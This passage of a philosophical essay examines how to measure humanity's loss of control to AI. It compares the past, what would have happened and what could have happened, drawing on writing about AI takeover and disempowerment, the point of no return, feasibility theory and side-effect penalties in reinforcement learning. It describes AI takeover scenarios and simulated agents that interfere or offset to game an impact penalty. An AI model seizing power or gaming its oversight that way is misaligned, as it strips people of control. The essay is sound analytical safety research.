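Assadi discusses some counterexamples. Some political constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them richer. People do seem to have made some lasting choices. But Assadi suspects that modern conditions make such choices easier to sustain than they will be later. Societies far above subsistence can sustain uncompetitive practices, and technology changes too quickly for competition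 to eliminate them. If growth and invention eventually slow, competitive pressure could return.

The past baseline has a problem if the last two centuries gave people unusual freedom to choose. Comparing the future with today would then mean comparing it with a peak, and some loss would be likely even if nobody had ever built AI.

Assadi thinks that humanity might still choose its future, for instance under a world government, and that advanced AI might help preserve whatever it chose. If some group of humans set the goals of the AI systems that ran most of society, and those goals never changed, Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future. Most people might have had no say in those goals, so they could have less control than they do now even in a future that humanity chose.

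### Technology and values without a designer

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee objects that people never had control to lose. Lee has spent 40 years writing software and used to think of his programs as his own creations. He now thinks this is a bit like being proud of groceries he brought home from the supermarket, when other people grew the food and built the roads. In his view, a programmer's tools, libraries and existing code shape a program more than the programmer's own decisions do, and the public then decides whether the program survives.

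Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back, and nobody copies one that sinks on its first voyage, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee thinks engineers are like the builders. They supply the variations, and other people's use of a product determines which ones spread. The product also changes its users. Facebook, for example, changed how people behave, which in turn changed Facebook. Lee calls this coevolution, and uses "digital creationism" for the belief that technology comes entirely from deliberate human design.

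He also asks who "we" refers to. He finds it absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything, and engineers, investors and politicians each have only part of the power. This is a good objection to careless talk about humanity steering its future, but it applies less to claims about a particular group, such as the agency's caseworkers.

Lee doesn't think people are helpless. He recommends nudging technology through incentives, penalties and public education, and says that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But if people can redirect technology this way, they have some control over it, and they would lose that control if their nudges stopped working. In a piece for Rorotoko about his book *The Coevolution*, Lee suggests that human culture and technology may be approaching a stage at which neither could live without the other. People in earlier centuries could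 manage without computers. If their descendants cannot, they have lost an option that people used to have, even though nobody designed either situation.

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, makes a similar argument about values. He starts from three assumptions:

- Human cultures can vary enormously.
- They have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy.
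- Technological and economic change will speed up more than fifty-fold in the next century or so.

At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, and that even without AI the future "was never going to be aligned". Some of us may live to see this change, and could come into conflict with younger, more powerful people. Hanson thinks people who fear AI are mostly afraid of this kind of change, which most of them had never pictured clearly before.

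In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson expects that many competing organisations will supply AI, and that law and customers will push them to make it behave. He thinks AI systems may gradually gain wealth relative to people, until humans live comfortably but no longer play a central role in running civilisation. He notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AI systems earn their position under the rules that now decide which humans are in charge. Hanson thinks AI isn't the fundamental problem if change takes civilisation somewhere we wouldn't like.

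Hanson's first two assumptions are about the past and seem safe enough. The speed-up is a forecast, and his argument depends on it, because at present rates of change our near descendants would be much less strange to us. If the speed-up comes mostly from AI, AI is a large part of the problem after all. People from very different cultures also share a biology that makes nearly all of them care about food, friendship and their children. AI systems need not have anything like it. Hanson expects developers to make them think and act roughly like humans, so that they fit human jobs. But software can do accounting very well without sharing any of an accountant's concerns.

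### What people can still lose

Even if no generation has controlled the distant future, people have had a good deal of control over their own lives. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world without their knowledge. These people may have almost as much say in what the world will be like in ten thousand years as a Stone Age forager had. But a forager could decide where to sleep and whom to live with, and actually do it. Kulveit and colleagues have something similar in mind when they compare a possible human future to the life of cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor influence.

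Partial influence can also be worth keeping. If people's influence falls from 0.3 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, that is still a loss, even though it was never 1. This is compatible with Lee's argument that people have much less control than they think, and with Assadi's history of farming.

Society's dependence on people is probably the best example, because nobody planned it. Kings needed peasants, and this limited how badly a king could treat them all. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments and ideologies have done terrible things, including genocide. They point out that these systems still relied on people, who kept some influence, and that systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed, though often far too late for the victims. Agriculture and industry never removed this limit. AI that can farm, fight and govern might be the first thing to remove it, and past unplanned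 change would then be a poor guide to what to expect.

Hanson's argument about values may also support the opposite conclusion from the one he draws. If our descendants would come to want things we would find monstrous, with or without AI, anyone who cares about that future has a reason to seek more control over it than people have had so far. Hanson worries that people would use such control to stop progress. He thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes we have seen, and we are mostly glad they couldn't.

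But nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their own values, so our approval is weak evidence. It would be more informative to know what people in the past would have thought after hearing all the arguments. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery is wrong, abolition went against his opinions but not against what he would have wanted on reflection. If he would still have been horrified, he had a reason to try to prevent abolition, even though we are glad he couldn't. Hanson links cultural change to technology and growth, but that doesn't show that earlier people would have approved of the change after hearing the arguments.

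Seeking more control over the future is dangerous, since a generation that could fix the values of its descendants might also make its own mistakes permanent. It could try to prevent the worst outcomes and leave the rest open. In any case, this reply is about how much control people should want, and anyone who makes it grants that people haven't had much. It doesn't show that they have lost any compared with the past. They might instead lose a potential for control that no generation has yet used, but to show that, we would have to compare the present with what people could have had.

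### Which kinds of control the historical argument reaches

The historical argument works against the claim that humanity is losing deliberate, collective control over its long-run future. If nobody had this kind of control in 1900 or in 8000 BC, nobody can be losing it now on the past baseline. Chin and colleagues largely accept the premise. They write that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed way of controlling itself, and that its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and countless institutions. But they define control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. People can have a little of this capacity and lose some of it, for instance through many separate and often sensible decisions to let machines handle things.

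The argument that humans never had control doesn't affect control of particular systems. Whether or not anyone chose agriculture, the agency's staff could reverse 60 decisions a day last year and can reverse 40 this year. Similarly, a patient who could once ask a doctor to reconsider now gets an automated refusal with no telephone number. These people had a specific power at a known date, and checking whether they still have it doesn't require a theory of history.

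Influence over institutions across decades is harder to judge, because the record is mixed. The best evidence of its loss would be something the public could once do and no longer can. Nuclear power is a useful precedent. Assadi cites it as a case where countries gave up a competitive advantage, and Hanson says that fifty years ago the public pictured a nuclear future vividly and "basically voted no". Suppose voters in 2040 want just as strongly to restrict some use of AI, but their governments cannot because hospitals, tax offices and armies no longer work without it. Those voters would have less control than voters had in the 1970s, even if neither group ever controlled where civilisation was going.

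## Measuring loss against what humans would or could have had

Even if voters in 2040 have less control than voters in the 1970s, AI may not be the reason. Trade treaties or government debt might have made big industries harder to restrict anyway. To find out how much control those voters lost because of AI, we would have to compare how much they have with how much they would have had in 2040 if events had gone differently.

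We can choose that alternative in two ways. The default counterfactual is what *would* have happened without the event in question. The feasible counterfactual is what people *could* have brought about, whether or not they would have tried. Suppose a man misses his train because the bus to the station never came. He would have caught the train if the bus had run, so he complains to the bus company. He could also have caught it by calling a taxi, and his wife complains to him because he didn't think of that.

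For the benefits agency, the default was 50 decisions a day and the feasible level was 70. The feasible level is usually higher than the default, because people rarely do the best they can, but it can be lower. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt, the tool that staff use to check decisions stops working, and the number they can reverse each day falls from 60 to 40. Without the bankruptcy, it would have stayed at 60, but the agency had no way to save the supplier and could have kept the number at 45 at best. The loss is then 20 decisions a day measured against the default, but only 5 measured against the feasible level.

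### Influence that humanity would otherwise have had

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people by seizing power:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, so that they can get people to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. A basketball coach has power over the team too, but this isn't domination if the players consent and the coach acts for their good.
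- *Incapacitation*: people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One can happen without the others. AI systems that took most of the world's farmland could incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. People might also live comfortably and take no orders, but have no say in where civilisation was going.

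Disenfranchisement is the closest of these to losing control of outcomes. Its baseline is the default counterfactual, as the words "would otherwise have" show. But Bales also writes that humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over civilisation's shape, which describes a shortfall that doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

The two versions can lead to different conclusions in one of Bales's own examples. People keep most of the Earth and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People then lack influence over nearly all of civilisation. Compared with what they would have had without the AI systems, they have lost an enormous amount if they would have settled the galaxy themselves, but nothing if they would never have got past Mars. They have also lost nothing compared with the past, because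 nobody has ever governed another star system. Bales accepts that some people would not call this disempowerment, and leaves the matter partly open because he thinks the right word depends partly on how bad the outcome is.

AI systems can also gain power without people losing any. Bales compares this to a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich and influential, while the patients can also do more than before. If AI systems took over some decisions but prevented a ruinous war, people might have less influence than before but more than they would have had otherwise. In Bales's view, the most radical kinds of disempowerment require strong assumptions, for example that AI systems pursue goals so large that they never have enough resources, and the arguments for these assumptions are still speculative.

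The default counterfactual also depends on which event we remove. Bales is writing about takeover, so the natural comparison is a world that has advanced AI but no takeover. Suppose people in that world would have drifted into letting AI decide everything. By this comparison, the takeover took little influence from them, because they would have lost it anyway. The comparison is a fair way to measure what difference the takeover made, but a poor way to measure what people lost by letting AI develop as it did, because they might have been able to avoid the drift too.

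### Control that people never used

Someone who inherits a piano and never learns to play it still loses something if thieves take it. In the same way, humanity could lose the potential to choose its future even if no generation has ever chosen one. This argument requires only that the potential exists and that AI could destroy it.

A bolder version adds that AI will take control of the future one way or another. Shaping how this happens would then be humanity's first and last chance to decide where civilisation goes. The bolder version is less likely to be true than the modest one because it makes more claims, but it would matter so much if true that someone could reasonably base most of their work on it.

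Writers on existential risk often use potential as their baseline. Bales quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers extinction and events that "permanently and drastically destroy" humanity's potential for desirable development. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* assumes, more optimistically, that humanity is in control of its own fate and can choose its future, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds. The claim about control is doubtful, given how farming and industry spread, but the claim that people can choose is easier to defend, because people can have a choice they have never made.

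People could lose this potential even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. It failed for political reasons that better engineering would not have fixed. Governments could miss a similar chance to agree about AI.

Potential is easy to claim. A man who has never trained can say he had the potential to win an Olympic medal, and it is hard to prove him wrong. Claims about humanity's potential to choose its future may be just as hard to disprove. To tell real potential from imagined potential, we need some test of what people could have done.

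### Testing what people could have done

Political philosophers have developed such tests to decide whether a proposed reform is realistic. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if it is one we "could actually bring ...". They turn this into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*.

The *binary test* gives a yes or a no. It is feasible for somebody to bring about an outcome only if doing so would not violate any hard constraint. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts logic and the laws of nature as hard constraints. She also includes some limits that can change, such as the most money a builder could possibly raise this year. Her version of the test is

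*O* is feasible if and only if *P*(*O* | *A*) > 0 for at least one available action *A*,

where *O* is the outcome and *P*(*O* | *A*) is the probability of getting it if someone takes the action. Nearly everything passes. Lawford-Smith wants the test to be weak, because a strict one would lead people to abandon good ideas that they might have achieved, but this means that it rarely settles anything.

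The *scalar test* measures how feasible something is. It takes account of soft constraints such as the economy, institutions and culture, which make success less likely but don't rule it out. Lawford-Smith defines the degree of feasibility as

*P*(*O* | *A*max),

where *A*max is the action with the best chance of success.

Suppose the agency's managers had three ways of trying to reach 70 decisions a day. Asking staff to work faster had a 5% chance of success, hiring temporary workers had a 30% chance, and training more reviewers while phasing in the new system had an 80% chance. The feasibility of reaching 70 was then 80%, the chance of success under the best option. If there was only a 10% chance that the managers would choose that option, and they would otherwise have done nothing, the chance that the agency would reach 70 was 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Someone asking what the agency could have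 done should use the 80% figure, because the 8% is a forecast of what it would do.

Forecasts about AI are easy to misread as claims about feasibility. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that he puts the odds of a good future at roughly 25–30%. In this future, countries make agreements about AI development and enforce them by verifying how computer hardware is used. These are the odds that humanity will reach that future, which depend partly on whether governments try. If governments had a 40% chance of making a serious attempt, and couldn't succeed without one, odds of 28% would mean that a serious attempt had a 70% chance of success.

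An account of feasibility should ignore whether anyone will try, because one based on the plain probability of an outcome would make far too much infeasible. Australia is almost certain not to invade Tuvalu, though it plainly could, as Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue*. Brennan and Southwood therefore proposed that an outcome is feasible for someone if they would be reasonably likely to succeed by trying. By this test, the Australian government could process refugees in Australia, though it is strongly disposed not to, but it could not end recreational drug use however hard it tried.

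Lawford-Smith doesn't count an agent's own lack of motivation as a limit on what is feasible for them, because people shouldn't be able to escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. Other people's motivation does count, as a soft constraint. Kim Jong-un could easily let people leave North Korea, but Australia could not easily take them in while he is unwilling to let them go. So if the head of an AI company says she couldn't have prevented a dangerous race because her rivals would have carried on without her, she may be right, but her rivals can't use their own eagerness as an excuse.

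People also call things infeasible when they mean expensive. Southwood thinks whether something is feasible is a separate question from how much it costs. Delaying a powerful AI system for five years might be very expensive and still be feasible, and it would deserve consideration if every alternative cost even more.

An account of feasibility must also deal with luck. Someone with no medical training could conceivably perform open-heart surgery successfully, and no law of nature forbids it. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, discusses this example, which comes from Zofia Stemplowska, and replies that feasibility is about what people can do intentionally. This often requires the relevant skill, the physical and psychological capacity to use it, and an opportunity to do so. By this standard, a programmer who might have stumbled on the design of a perfectly controllable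 AI system by typing at random could not feasibly have built it.

Hamlin also distinguishes absolute feasibility from feasibility relative to the knowledge of the time. Space flight was feasible in the absolute sense in 1905, but not relative to what anyone then knew. If there is a reliable way to control very capable AI that nobody has thought of, then controlling it today is likewise feasible only in the absolute sense. To be realistic, the feasible counterfactual should assume the knowledge people had, plus whatever they could have found out in time by looking.

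Hamlin also warns that several things may each be feasible without being feasible together. The agency could perhaps have trained enough reviewers to reach 70, or used the same money to cut the wait for a first payment from six weeks to two. If it chose the shorter wait, it still has less control than it could have had, but it gained faster first payments in return. Silva prefers to ask about one goal at a time and consider the combinations afterwards. Otherwise, he writes, we couldn't say that he is able to bake a chocolate cake next Sunday without first checking that he could also make every other dish he likes. For judging a loss of control, it seems best to estimate the 70 on its own, following Silva, and then report what the agency would have had to give up to reach it, following Hamlin.

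### People who cannot bring themselves to try

Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish, and that somebody is drowning in water full of harmless ones. Phelps would easily save the person if he went in, but there is no prospect of him overcoming his fear. The conditional account, which judges people by what would happen if they tried, implies that it is feasible for Phelps to save the person. Many people think this is wrong, though some philosophers accept it. Silva's condition about psychological capacity seems to give the opposite answer.

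Lawford-Smith agrees that an extreme phobia or addiction can make a person unable to act. She thinks milder cases may be little more than a failure to try, and excuses about AI will mostly resemble these. Suppose a company's board would dismiss any chief executive who proposed delaying a product for safety testing. The board's attitude constrains the chief executive, because it is other people's motivation. But the board's own motivation doesn't show that the board was unable to delay the product. An organisation might be unable to try if, for example, its rules required a unanimous vote from members who would never agree.

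How people use the word "feasible" probably won't settle the matter. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood notes that competent speakers use it both with and without regard to someone's will. He suggests looking at the concept's purpose, which he takes to be separating actions worth deliberating about from those that aren't. We can apply this to the past. In January the agency's managers could sensibly have discussed training more reviewers, even if most of the managers were always going to vote against it. Deliberation may be pointless for Phelps when he is standing on the beach, but a few months earlier it would have made sense for him to consider getting treatment for his phobia.

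### Acting earlier

Phelps's treatment is an example of *dynamic feasibility*, in which acting earlier makes a later outcome possible. Lawford-Smith gives the example that she can't speak Portuguese now, but can enrol in a class and learn to speak it later. Controlling an AI system may often be like this. A company that wants to check a system's reasoning next year may need to design the system so that its reasoning is readable, hire people who can read it, and give them time to practise.

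David Wiens objects that nothing becomes feasible in this way. He argues that if a series of steps leads to an outcome, the outcome was feasible all along, by a complicated route. Silva replies with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. The share of Americans who supported it rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger and more tolerant generations replaced older ones. Silva concludes that legalising it was not highly feasible in the 1980s and became so later.

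Much of this disagreement goes away if we specify two dates, one for when people start and one for when they need the result. In 1988, campaigners had very little chance of legalising same-sex marriage nationwide by 1989, but a better chance by 2015. Silva is still right that some of the change came from the passage of time, which campaigners could not speed up. The claim that people could have controlled this AI system is also incomplete unless we specify when they would have had to begin.

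Another objection, which Silva attributes to Wiens and David Miller, is that nobody can judge what will be feasible in the distant future. Silva accepts this for periods of several centuries but not for a few decades. People can also reduce the uncertainty by committing early. Silva discusses *sunrise laws*, which legislators pass now but which take effect many years later, when fewer of their likely opponents have something to lose. He mentions France's 2017 decision to ban sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040. A parliament could likewise pass a law today requiring every hospital to show, from 2036, that it can run for a week without AI. Hospitals that depend heavily on AI by 2036 might never agree to such a law then, but many of them could still plan for it in 2026.

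### Three questions about controlling AI

The *oversight threshold* is the level of AI ability beyond which people, with the tools they have, can no longer reliably judge what a system does. When somebody says that humans could or couldn't have controlled AI beyond this level, they may be answering any of three questions:

- Could people control a particular system that is already past the threshold?
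- Could they have built a different system that was equally capable but controllable?
- Could they have stayed below the threshold?

Whoever runs an existing AI system has to control it with the design it already has. The definition of the threshold doesn't make this impossible. Limits set in advance may be enough, as with fuel injection, and an operator might be able to restrict what the system can reach without understanding its decisions. But the limits have to hold without relying on anyone to notice when they start to fail.

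It would have been up to developers to build a controllable alternative, and they would have had to start much earlier. This could have been feasible even if nobody could control the system they actually built. Similarly, a house with bad foundations may be beyond repair even though its builders could have put a sound one on the same plot.

Staying below the threshold requires restraint, but not necessarily any new way of controlling AI. Many companies and governments may have to show restraint at once, so knowing what is feasible for one of them may not help much in judging what is feasible for all. If people had better tools, the threshold would be higher, and they could stay below it with more capable AI.

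Suppose the agency now buys a much more capable system, and staff can reverse only 10 decisions out of 100. They could have reversed 15 with the best possible effort after installation. A different system, equally capable but designed for inspection, would have allowed 50, and keeping a simpler system would have allowed 70. The loss is therefore 5, 40 or 60 decisions, depending on which of these alternatives is the baseline. A supplier who argues that nobody could have got much more control out of this system is correct, but is measuring the loss only against the first baseline, which gives the smallest figure.

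*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* shows how easily what humans would do can be confused with what they could do. It argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Two of its premises are that if people can build AI capable of this, incentives and coordination problems will lead them to build it, and that some of this AI will be misaligned because alignment seems to be a hard technical problem. The first premise predicts that people won't refrain from building such AI, but it doesn't show that they can't, because people can act against their incentives. The second suggests that an attempt to build a capable and controllable system is unlikely to succeed, but not that success is impossible.

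If these premises are true, any one company's decision may cause almost no loss relative to the default counterfactual, because another company would have built something similar. The loss relative to the feasible counterfactual could still be very large. Someone who is pessimistic about what people will do can therefore consistently think that people are giving up a great deal of control they could have kept.

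### When control was already hopeless

Under the feasible counterfactual, people lose nothing when they have no control over an AI system that nobody could control, because the most control they could have is zero. If the same system were a little easier to control, people could have less control than was feasible, and that would count as a loss. A company could apparently avoid ever being responsible for a loss of control by making its systems completely uncontrollable.

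The natural reply is that the loss happened earlier, when people lost their options. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about planning in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, and that this might be years before AI systems hold any political power. In one of his examples, AI is not yet very capable except at persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. In another, AI is making so much money that political opposition to slowing it down is too strong.

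To measure this for the agency, let *M*(*t*) be the largest number of decisions that staff could reverse in September if the agency started doing its best at date *t*. In March, the agency signs a long contract that prevents it from replacing or inspecting the system. In June, the last people who know how to check decisions by hand leave.

| Starting date | Most decisions staff could reverse in September | Fall since the previous date |
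|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | |
| April | 30 | 40 |
| July | 10 | 20 |
| September | 10 | 0 |

When a newspaper discovers in September that staff can reverse only 10 decisions, nobody could have done more that month. But the loss of 60 remains, with 40 due to the contract and 20 to the departures. *M* can also rise, for instance if somebody invents a better way to check decisions, and it can fall without any particular event, simply because people wait too long.

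We often blame people for making themselves unable to meet their obligations. Someone who gambles away borrowed money on Friday can't repay it on Saturday, but few lenders would accept this as an excuse. Southwood mentions such cases, in which people deliberately or carelessly make it infeasible to do what they ought, as one reason many philosophers reject the principle that "ought" implies "feasible". If we say that on Friday the gambler lost the ability to repay, we can blame them for that loss without claiming that they could have repaid the money on Saturday.

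Some readers of Kokotajlo's post raised a good objection to the idea of a single point of no return. One compares it to the moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball with a net, which depends on the net. A ball that starts from rest reaches 9.8 metres per second after one second, so a net that can hold it only up to that speed has to catch it within the first second, while a net that works at twice the speed allows two seconds. The commenter also expects influence to decline over many events, including the founding of OpenAI, so that no one date is when everything went wrong. Kokotajlo agrees that a point of no return is relative to some group and its influence, and his post allows for gradual loss.

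This objection is a problem for anyone who wants one date, but less of a problem for a table like the agency's, which can show every fall. It does require us to name the people and the means available to them. The agency's managers lost most of their options in March. Parliament could perhaps have cancelled the contract by law, so its options stayed open longer.

Another commenter suggests that if AI can't be aligned at all, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage described his Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. If Babbage had kept quiet, we might have avoided the path to AI. The commenter adds that it is a mistake to look for a single date, but the example shows how far back the search for a lost option could go.

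There are two reasons to set the baseline well after 1837. First, nobody then knew enough to prevent dangerous AI on purpose, so if Babbage's silence had prevented it, that would have been luck, like the amateur's successful heart operation. Second, Babbage's design ruled out few later options. Even if nobody can align or control highly capable AI, people could still have decided in 1950 or 2000 not to build it, unless some other constraint made this infeasible.

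The feasible counterfactual shows no loss at all only if the answer to all three questions was no at every date when someone understood enough to act, and in that case it is right. Similarly, a patient with an incurable disease is less healthy than before, but she hasn't lost any health that a better doctor could have saved.

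## How to construct the world used for comparison

The example stipulated that the benefits agency's default counterfactual was 50 decisions a day. A real parliamentary committee would have to work the number out, after first deciding which alternative to imagine. If the agency had not bought its new system in January, it might have kept the old one, bought another product in March, or spent the money on caseworkers. Staff would have had a different amount of control in each case, so the committee needs a rule for choosing which one counts as "what would have happened otherwise".

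### Three rules from research on side effects

AI researchers have written such rules down exactly, because they wanted a computer to apply them. Some AI agents learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route, the robot will probably break the vase. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some have proposed a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent that takes action *aₜ* in state *sₜ* a total reward of

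*r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − *β* · *d*(*sₜ₊₁*; *s′ₜ₊₁*),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state *s′*, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. A cooking robot can still break eggs for an omelette if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

They consider three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline*, *s*₀, is the world as it was when the agent began.
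- The *inaction baseline*, *sₜ*⁽⁰⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline*, *sₜ*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last moment and had skipped only its last action.

The starting-state baseline can lead an agent to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The agent's task is only to reach another square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

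The inaction baseline avoids interference, because the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing. It fails in another test, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. Designers reward the agent for taking the vase off. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns 10 points for doing so and loses 1 point for every later step at which the world differs from the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a difference, and the agent loses 30 points over 30 steps. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting its 10 points and then *offsetting* its action by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

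With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it collects the reward. Doing nothing afterward brings no further penalty, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts an intact vase on a belt, there is no visible damage yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare what happens later. With this change and a suitable measure of difference, their agents avoided both failures.

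However, people sometimes want offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise rule penalises the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, and gives it no credit for closing the door behind it. They conclude that researchers need a new baseline that allows this kind of offsetting but doesn't allow the robot to destroy the rescued vase.

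### Applying the rules to human control

Each rule has a counterpart for the benefits agency.

| Rule | World used for comparison | What the committee would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Before the agency installed the system | Control compared with the past |
| Inaction | Now, if the agency had never installed it | Control compared with the default counterfactual |
| Stepwise inaction | Now, if the agency had skipped only its latest step | Control lost through that one step |

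The failures also have counterparts in the agency example. If parliament punished the agency's managers for any fall below last year's 60 decisions, they would have a reason to stop experienced caseworkers from retiring, which is interference. If parliament told them to restore things to how they would be had the agency never bought the system, they might remove it after claimants had come to depend on it. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on them. A committee can use the inaction baseline to find out what the agency lost by buying the system without concluding that the agency should now remove it.

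The stepwise rule helps find which decision did the damage, but it can hide a slow decline because each step looks small. It also needs the correction for delayed effects. The day after the agency signed the contract that stopped it from replacing or inspecting its system, staff could reverse as many decisions as the day before. The committee would see the loss only by comparing September under the contract with September without it.

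The analogy with human control fails in several ways. Programmers define a "do nothing" action for a simulated agent, but it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean for a company or an agency. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing, and an agency that switched off its payment system would leave people without money. Researchers can also rerun a simulation to see what would have happened, while the committee has to estimate it.

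A less obvious problem is that the penalty may protect the AI system's options rather than people's. Krakovna and colleagues' preferred measure compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached from the baseline. An AI system could keep all of its own options open while people lost theirs. To measure human control, we would need to assess what people can still bring about. We would also want to count only reductions in this ability as losses, whereas some measures in this field penalise increases too.

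Other people barely react in these simulated worlds. For example, the customer eats the sushi whatever the agent does. But competing companies watch each other closely, which makes it much harder to say what would have happened without one of them.

### Baselines in the theory of harm

Philosophers who study harm have the same problem with well-being in place of control. According to the most popular view, the *counterfactual comparative account*, which Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends with some changes, an event *e* is harmful overall for a person *S* if and only if

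*W*(*S*, without *e*) > *W*(*S*, with *e*),

where *W* is how well off *S* is, and "without *e*" refers to the possible world most similar to ours in which *e* doesn't happen. If we replace well-being with control, this is the default counterfactual.

A historical account of harm compares people with how they were before. In its simplest form, it gives the wrong result when a doctor slows a patient's worsening disease, an example from Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the doctor has helped her. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a more careful version, in which an event harms someone if it *causes* them to be worse off than before. The disease caused the patient's decline, so the treatment doesn't count as harming her. Similarly, a new system that slowed the agency's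 loss of control wouldn't count as causing it.

Immerman objects to this causal version with a case in which you push someone out of the path of a car and they skin a knee. The push causes them to be worse off than before, yet it saves their life. Zhou has a reasonable answer, because the account is about harm in some respect, and a skinned knee is that kind of harm. But whether the push was harmful overall still seems to depend on what would have happened without it.

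Non-comparative accounts have no baseline of this kind. They hold that someone suffers harm if they are in a bad state, whatever came before or might have happened instead. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence has suffered harm, although average intelligence isn't a bad state. Conversely, a magician who gives a man a mediocre arm to replace one he lost leaves him in a bad state without harming him.

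*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) combines the historical and non-comparative views. On this account, people suffer harm if their well-being has fallen or if they are badly off, as with someone born with a painful condition. Unruh also separates being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone. This distinction is useful for judging loss of control, because people born in 2060 into a society run entirely by AI could be badly off for having no say, even if they had lost nothing compared with their own past and perhaps nobody alive was to blame.

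### Whether any baseline is privileged

The counterfactual account has trouble with *preemption*, in which one bad event prevents a worse one. In a much-discussed invented case by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. Thanks to his anger-management classes, he stops there. If he hadn't choked the philosopher, he would have torn the philosopher's arms off, so the account implies that the choking did the philosopher good. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) explains that this makes it easier for malevolent people to count as benefactors, because what they would have done instead is so bad.

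Norcross considers two other readings of "if the act had not been performed": that the agent did nothing, or that the agent wasn't there. He rejects both because of another case, in which a scientist is about to cause a victim excruciating pain but first lets a visitor press one of a hundred buttons. Button 0 prevents all the pain, each higher button prevents less, and button 99 prevents almost none. The visitor presses 99. The victim is slightly better off than if the visitor had done nothing or stayed at home, yet Norcross thinks pressing button 99 plainly harmed the victim. He concludes that no baseline is privileged. On his view, an act is only better or worse than particular alternatives, and the conversation determines which alternative we have in mind when we call it harmful.

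Eggleston replies that pressing 99 helps the victim, though only a monster would choose it over 0. We can condemn the visitor without calling her act a harm. Eggleston then adds eleven buttons to the case, ten of which would make the pain worse than doing nothing. If Norcross says the new buttons turn pressing 99 into a benefit, his verdict depends too heavily on buttons nobody pressed. If he says it is still a harm, that seems even less plausible than before. Eggleston also finds it odd that someone could truthfully call an act harmful one day and truthfully deny it the next just because the conversation had changed.

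For control, we can mostly avoid this dispute by naming the baseline, as in "Staff control 20 fewer decisions than last year." Suppose a minister could have restored all the control an agency had lost, but restored control of only one decision. That result is one decision better than the default and far short of what was feasible. Norcross is right that both comparisons are legitimate, but once we say which one we mean, the truth of the claim doesn't depend on the conversation.

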